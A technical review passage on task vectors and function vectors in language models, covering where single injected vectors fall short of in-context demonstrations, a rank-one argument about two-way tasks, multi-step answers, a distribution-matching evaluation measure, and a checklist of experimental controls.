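A single vector often falls short even on the simple word tasks that researchers designed it for. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested function vectors and Hendel's vectors on up to 36 models with 1.5 to 70 billion weights. The 11 tasks were antonyms, past tenses, country capitals, and translation into and out of four languages. The table shows how many combinations of model and task exceeded a given fraction of the accuracy that the same model reached with five demonstrations.

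| Vector | Half | 75% | 90% | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector, default settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vector, best settings | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
| Hendel's hidden state, best layer | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

Some of these failures come from poor settings. In Mistral 7B, for example, the function vector for capitals had no effect until it included 128 heads, and it kept improving up to 512, about half of the heads in the model. Ten heads were enough for GPT-J. But even the scores in the second row of the table are inflated. For each layer, Da Silva and colleagues tried 64 combinations of strength and number of heads and kept the best score, with only 50 test pairs per task, so some of the best scores must be partly due to luck.

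They also compared the models' architectures, including the number of layers, number of heads and vocabulary size, but found no pattern that explains which models respond well.

Better settings don't help when the vector lacks part of the task. This can happen when no single demonstration shows the rule, when different queries need opposite operations, or when the answer takes several steps.

### Rules that take several demonstrations to show

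The pair "Japan → Tokyo" is almost enough to identify the task, but "wkc → 0" fits many possible rules. Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Distributed Rule Vectors is A Key Mechanism in Large Language Models* (later retitled *Label Words as Local Task Vectors*), compared two such tasks in LLaMA 7B. The model had to name capitals in one, and in the other answer 0 for a string of fewer than six characters and 1 for a longer one. A single demonstration raised accuracy on capitals from 0 to 70%. On strings, where guessing scores 50%, the model needed more than seven demonstrations to pass 80%.

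When Zheng and colleagues moved the last token's hidden state into a run without demonstrations, the model named capitals about as well as it did with real demonstrations. On the strings, it stayed close to 50%. They then moved several hidden states at once:

1. Run the model on eight correct demonstrations and save the hidden state of each answer token (the 0 or 1) at one layer.
2. Start a second run with eight different strings and random answers.
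3. At the same layer, replace the hidden state of each answer token with a saved one.
4. Let the model finish and answer the final query.

Each answer token comes after its string, so its hidden state can combine information from both. In the middle layers, this replacement brought accuracy on the strings close to the level with real demonstrations, and replacing more answer tokens worked better. The method also worked for capitals, though at earlier layers than the single vector did. Zheng and colleagues conclude that information about capitals is first stored at the answer tokens and then gathers in one vector, while information about the string rule stays spread out.

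Their results on a wider set of rules are less clear-cut. The single vector in the third column is an average over several prompts.

| Rule for answering 1 | Real demonstrations | One vector, averaged | One vector, from one prompt | Answer-token vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than five letters, only a and b | 78% | 61% | 57% | 66% |
| More than five letters, any letters | 72% | 56% | 54% | 63% |
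| Digit is at least 5 | 64% | 62% | 55% | 60% |
| Second number is at least the first, 8 demonstrations | 57% | 51% | 50% | 53% |
| Second number is at least the first, 16 demonstrations | 71% | 56% | 55% | 61% |

On the first rule, demonstrations added 28 points over guessing. The answer-token vectors recovered 16 of these points, and the averaged single vector recovered 11. Zheng and colleagues say that the answer-token vectors did better on every task, but the averaged vector scored two points higher on digits. Their claim that task vectors "do not exist" for such rules is too strong, because a single vector carries some of the rule.

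The model may also never work out a rule. It could instead copy the answer of the demonstration closest in length to the new string, like the nearest-neighbour method that Hendel and colleagues contrasted with their own account. No fixed vector could then fully replace the demonstrations. Zheng and colleagues have some evidence against this. Comparing lengths would require length information, so they removed the directions that encode string length from the answer tokens' hidden states. Accuracy dropped when they did this in early layers, but hardly changed at layer 13, where the answer-token vectors work. However, the method removes only what a linear readout can find, so some length information may have survived.

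### The limit on one averaged demonstration

*Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* gives a theoretical reason why one vector might fail. The paper proposes that an injected task vector acts like a single demonstration, a weighted average of the real ones. It starts from the simplified attention layer in which a demonstration counts for more when its input resembles the query. Leaving out the constant, that layer predicts

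$$\hat{y} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i\,(x_i \cdot x_{\text{query}}) = W x_{\text{query}}, \qquad W = \sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i x_i^{\top}$$

Each demonstration adds one term to the matrix $W$, so with many demonstrations the output can point in many independent directions. The number of these directions is the rank of $W$. Now let a vector replace all the demonstrations with one average, using weights $\beta_i$:

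$$\bar{x} = \sum_i \beta_i x_i, \qquad \bar{y} = \sum_i \beta_i y_i, \qquad W_{\text{vec}} = \bar{y}\,\bar{x}^{\top}$$

This matrix has rank one. Whatever the query, the output is some multiple of $\bar{y}$.

The problem appears in a task that runs in both directions, such as switching the case of a letter, so that "a" becomes "A" and "A" becomes "a". We represent "a" by $(1, 0)$ and "A" by $(0, 1)$. Two demonstrations, one in each direction, give the left-hand matrix below. Averaging them with equal weights makes both $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ equal to $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$, which gives the right-hand matrix.

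$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_{\text{vec}} = \begin{pmatrix} \tfrac14 & \tfrac14 \\ \tfrac14 & \tfrac14 \end{pmatrix}$$

The first matrix swaps the two letters correctly. The second turns both "a" and "A" into $(\tfrac14, \tfrac14)$, which favors neither answer. Putting all the weight on the first demonstration doesn't help, because "a" then gives "A" but "A" gives $(0, 0)$.

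No other choice of weights works either. If $W_{\text{vec}}$ turns $x$ into $y$ and $y$ back into $x$, both must be multiples of $\bar{y}$, so $y = cx$ for some $c$. Applying the matrix twice to $x$ gives $c^2 x$, which must equal $x$, so $c$ is 1 or −1. A rank-one matrix can therefore do a two-way task only if each output equals its input, as in copying, or is its negative, as might be true of antonyms.

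The paper tested this prediction on LLaMA 7B with ten demonstrations and Hendel's method. Each cell shows the accuracy with demonstrations, then the accuracy with the vector.

| Pair of tasks | Forward only | Backward only | Both mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowercase and uppercase | 100%, 91% | 100%, 99% | 100%, 55% |
| Present and "-ing" form | 99%, 95% | 100%, 97% | 80%, 41% |
| Singular and plural | 88%, 78% | 94%, 89% | 76%, 51% |
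| English and French | 83%, 84% | 82%, 70% | 54%, 35% |
| Present and past tense | 98%, 91% | 99%, 96% | 52%, 33% |
| Copying a letter | | | 100%, 98% |
| Antonyms | | | 83%, 73% |

The vector worked in either direction alone but lost much of its accuracy when the directions were mixed. On the mixed letter-case task, the model usually produced the right letter but not reliably in the right case. Copying and antonyms, the two exceptions that the theory allows, held up much better. The letter-case result is the most convincing because the model had no trouble with that mixed task when given demonstrations, whereas on past tenses it got only 52% right even with them.

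Taken literally, though, the theory also rules out ordinary capitalization, on which the real vector scored 91%. A rank-one matrix can only produce multiples of a single vector, but this task requires "A" for one query and "B" for another, which aren't multiples of the same vector. The model's later layers must therefore do more than the simplified formula, presumably by using letter pairs stored in the weights. Wang and colleagues support the proposal's claim that demonstrations add up to the vector. But the claim that the vector then acts like a single demonstration rests mainly on small simplified transformers, where injecting a vector did about as well as giving one demonstration.

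The dummy query could also explain the failures. If the prompt used to make the vector ends in "d →", the right continuation is a capital, and the saved state may encode "answer with a capital" instead of "switch the case". Such a vector would get about half of an evenly mixed set right. Sorting the errors by the case of the dummy letter would show whether this happened. Another test would be to train a vector on mixed queries by gradient descent. If that vector worked, the failures would be due to the extraction method rather than a limit on what one vector can do.

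### Injecting several vectors

The paper's remedy is to put a vector at every arrow instead of only the last one. A prompt with four demonstrations and a query has five arrows, so the method runs five separate sets of demonstrations, saves a vector from each, and replaces the hidden states at all five arrows. The table shows the results for two-way tasks in LLaMA 13B.

| Demonstrations in the prompt | No vector | One vector, last arrow | A vector at every arrow |
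|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.3% | 50.7% | |
| 1 | 44.8% | 60.4% | 61.8% |
| 2 | 56.5% | 62.4% | 64.5% |
| 3 | 62.2% | 66.5% | 68.1% |
| 4 | 67.2% | 70.4% | 72.5% |

The additional vectors raised accuracy by 1.3 to 2.1 points, while the standard deviations over five repeats ranged from about 0.8 to 2.2 points. On translation and changes of word form, they slightly lowered accuracy in six of eight comparisons. The paper's description of the gains as consistent holds for its averages over all tasks but not for each type of task.

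Most of the improvement came from the first vector. With one demonstration in the prompt, it added almost 16 points, but it also carried information from demonstrations that weren't in the prompt. A fairer comparison would put all those demonstrations in the prompt.

This method and Zheng and colleagues' method both keep demonstrations, or stand-ins for them, in the prompt, so they lose some of the computational savings that make task vectors attractive. They are more useful for locating information than for replacing a prompt.

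### Answers that take several steps

Most studies of task vectors use fewer than 20 tasks, usually with one-word answers. *One Task Vector is not Enough* (Tikhonov, Oseledets and Tutubalina, 2026) introduces a set of 3,096 tasks built from Alpaca, a collection of instructions and responses. The tasks include rewriting sentences, sorting lists and classifying topics. Another language model graded each answer from 0 to 10 for format and for correctness. A person graded 50 of the answers and agreed closely with the model's grades.

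Tikhonov and colleagues applied Hendel's method to Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B with six demonstrations. The vectors outperformed the query alone but did worse than demonstrations. In the layer sweep, average correctness stayed below 3 out of 10 even at the best layer, and the method worked well on only a small share of the tasks. Format scores were consistently higher than correctness scores, so the vector often conveyed what kind of answer to give without enabling the model to answer correctly.

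Length alone doesn't explain the failures. With the vector, Llama translated a whole sentence about a dystopian novel into good French, changing only "the novel" to "this book". It also turned "It's crucial to save water" into "Save water". But when asked for the type of each item in "Banana, Pen, Shark", it repeated the three words in various orders. When asked to label the parts of speech in a sentence, it repeated the sentence. With demonstrations, it attempted both tasks properly. Tikhonov and colleagues conclude that one vector suits tasks with a single step and fails on tasks that combine several. They based this on the tasks where the vector did best and worst, and didn't sort all 3,096 tasks by number of steps. They also give no separate results for mathematics or step-by-step reasoning.

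They examined one such task more closely by having Llama turn car advertisements into records with a color, a city and a model. In one condition, they injected a single vector at the arrow. In another, they injected a new vector at each step, taken from the matching place in a demonstration's record. The table shows the average probability of the correct next token over 100 advertisements.

| Next token | No injection | One vector at the arrow | Matching vector at each step |
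|---|---|---|---|
| The word "color" | 0% | 0% | 81% |
| The car's color | 2% | 2% | 61% |
| The word "city" | 0% | 0% | 74% |
| The car's city | 54% | 55% | 93% |
| The word "model" | 4% | 4% | 42% |
| The car's model | 39% | 39% | 83% |

The single vector made almost no difference. But the results for the words "color", "city" and "model" are weak evidence for separate task vectors, because these words are the same in every record. A state saved just before "color" may already contain that word, the kind of leak that the dummy query in Hendel's method prevents. The rows for the car's own details don't have this problem. The state saved before "green" in a demonstration helped the model write "gray" for a gray car, so it must carry something like "give the color here".

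These results agree with those of Li and colleagues, who found that the vector for each operation in a sequence appears just before the model uses it. Such a sequence of vectors could in principle replace demonstrations, but we would have to know in advance at which token each one belongs. This is easy to work out for a record with a fixed layout but hard for free text.

### Comparing the whole output distribution

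Accuracy records only whether the top answer is right. Kwon and colleagues propose judging a vector by how closely the model's answer probabilities match those it gives with demonstrations. For a query $x$ and possible labels $c$, they average the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another:

$$d = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\sum_c P_{\text{dem}}(c \mid x)\,\log \frac{P_{\text{dem}}(c \mid x)}{P_{\text{vec}}(c \mid x)}\right]$$

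Here $P_{\text{dem}}$ comes from the run with demonstrations and $P_{\text{vec}}$ from the run with the vector. Suppose a model gives "positive" a probability of 90% and "negative" 10% after seeing demonstrations. A vector that leads to 80% and 20% has a distance of 0.04, and one that leads to 55% and 45% has a distance of 0.29. With either vector, the model picks "positive", so its accuracy on this query is the same. The distance can also be computed without correct labels for the test queries.

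Kwon and colleagues checked the measure on four kinds of vector, two models and four classification datasets, with 20 random draws of 30 demonstrations each. Draws that gave a smaller distance tended to give higher accuracy, and most correlations were stronger than 0.6.

They then designed the linear task vector to make this distance small. It uses a matrix to compute a new vector for each query. Of the five methods compared, it had the smallest distance on all eight datasets in Llama 3.1 8B, and the highest average accuracy in all five models they tested. The average accuracies in Llama 2 13B were as follows.

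| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Bare prompt | 59.2% |
| Function vector | 60.0% |
| Hendel's hidden state | 69.4% |
| Best earlier method | 70.2% |
| Linear task vector | 79.5% |
| 30 demonstrations | 83.0% |

Fitting the matrix on more queries also improved both measures. In Llama 3.1 8B, going from 64 to 256 queries reduced the distance from 0.229 to 0.147 and raised accuracy from 72.2% to 75.2%. But the method's lead over others doesn't show that matching the distribution helps, because the method also makes a new vector for every query, which gives it more freedom than a fixed vector. When the model had to predict the values of a linear function, the method had a mean squared error of 5.13, only slightly better than a function vector's 5.23, while demonstrations did better at 3.97.

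The measure has two flaws. First, it treats the model's behavior with demonstrations as ideal, so it penalizes a vector that corrects the model's mistakes. Some of the vectors that Yang and colleagues trained gave higher accuracy than eight demonstrations, and the measure could rank them below a worse vector. Second, it compares only the probabilities of the labels, rescaled to add up to 100%. It therefore doesn't measure whether the vector gets the model to answer with a label at all, which is much of what a task vector does for classification. A model that gives "positive" a probability of 0.9%, "negative" 0.1% and other words the remaining 99% would score the same as one that gives the two labels 90% and 10%.

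### A test procedure

Most errors in this field are quick to check for. The table uses a function vector for country capitals as its example, but all the checks except the one on random heads also apply to other vectors.

| Check | Error it catches |
|---|---|
| Score the bare query and the full set of demonstrations | Crediting the vector with answers the model already gives, or blaming it for a task the model can't do |
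| Score every query, including those the model gets wrong with demonstrations | Inflating the score by filtering the queries |
| Build a vector from equally many random heads in the same layers | Crediting the chosen heads with an effect that any heads would have |
| Inject a random vector and another task's vector, both of equal length | Mistaking a stronger push for information about the task |
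| Try many layers, strengths and numbers of heads on separate queries | Rejecting a good vector because of one poor setting, or accepting a lucky one |
| Use prompt formats that played no part in making the vector | Mistaking information about the format for information about the task |
| Count the queries that go from right to wrong | Missing harm that the average hides |
| Inject the vector into unrelated text | Missing damage to the model's other abilities |

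*Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) counts a vector as successful if its accuracy is close to that with demonstrations and above that of the bare query. This criterion requires both comparison scores but sets no threshold, so it is more informative to report how much of the gain from demonstrations the vector recovers. In an invented example about capitals, the bare query scores 10%, ten demonstrations 80%, the function vector 59%, and an equally long vector for antonyms 24%. The function vector recovers 49 of the 70 points gained, or 70%. The antonym vector recovers 20% without any information about capitals, so only 50% of the gain depends on having the right vector.

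A vector from another task is usually a stricter control than a random vector, as it was in Shan's experiment. An experiment that inserts two vectors together can also control for strength by doubling one of them instead, as Davidson and colleagues did. For Hendel's method, the control should also overwrite the hidden state, because erasing the old state can change the answer by itself.

The best layer varies too much between models for a fixed choice to be safe. Tikhonov and colleagues found it at layer 15 of 32 in Llama 3 8B and layer 24 of 36 in Qwen3 8B, and the fixed layer used by Davidson and colleagues worked poorly for Llama 3.1 8B. But a sweep over layers should use separate queries from the final test, because the best score in the sweep is partly luck. With 50 queries and a true accuracy of 50%, a score has a standard error of 7 points, so the best of 30 equally good, independent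 settings would score about 64% by chance. Neighbouring layers give similar results, so the real bias is smaller, but not zero.

Nadaf (2026) ran the largest test of new formats in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, making vectors for 12 tasks in six models and moving each one between eight templates per task. In Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy on antonyms, plurals and past tenses fell by less than 10 points in a new template. English-to-Spanish translation lost the most, 17.6 points. However, every template names its task, as in "The opposite of hot is", so the prompt conveys the task even without the vector. A harder test would use templates that don't mention the task, and would include a change to multiple choice. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson found that this change made function vectors for the same concept nearly unrelated.

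Nadaf also reports that vectors with over 90% accuracy still decode to incoherent lists of words, so reading the list can't replace any of the checks above.

The averages in Nadaf's study almost never fell below the bare-query score, but an average can hide harm to individual queries. If accuracy rises from 60% to 80%, the vector may have corrected 20 answers in 100, or corrected 35 and made 15 correct answers wrong. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found that steering vectors made from seven types of prompt all helped on average but often pushed individual samples in the wrong direction.

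If the vector still fails after the sweep while demonstrations succeed, the errors can indicate why. Accuracy of about 50% on a two-way task suggests that the vector holds only one direction. If the first words are correct but later ones are wrong, later steps may need their own vectors. If accuracy stays near chance on a rule that takes many demonstrations to show, replacing the answer tokens' hidden states will show whether those states contain the information.

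To check the effect on unrelated text, a researcher can inject the vector at the same layer and strength into ordinary passages and prompts for other tasks, then measure the rise in prediction error and the loss of accuracy. Da Silva and colleagues cite earlier work in which steering a model towards one goal harmed its general abilities. The check matters most for vectors that act at every token. A vector injected only at the last token of one kind of prompt can't affect other prompts unless the software injects it by mistake.
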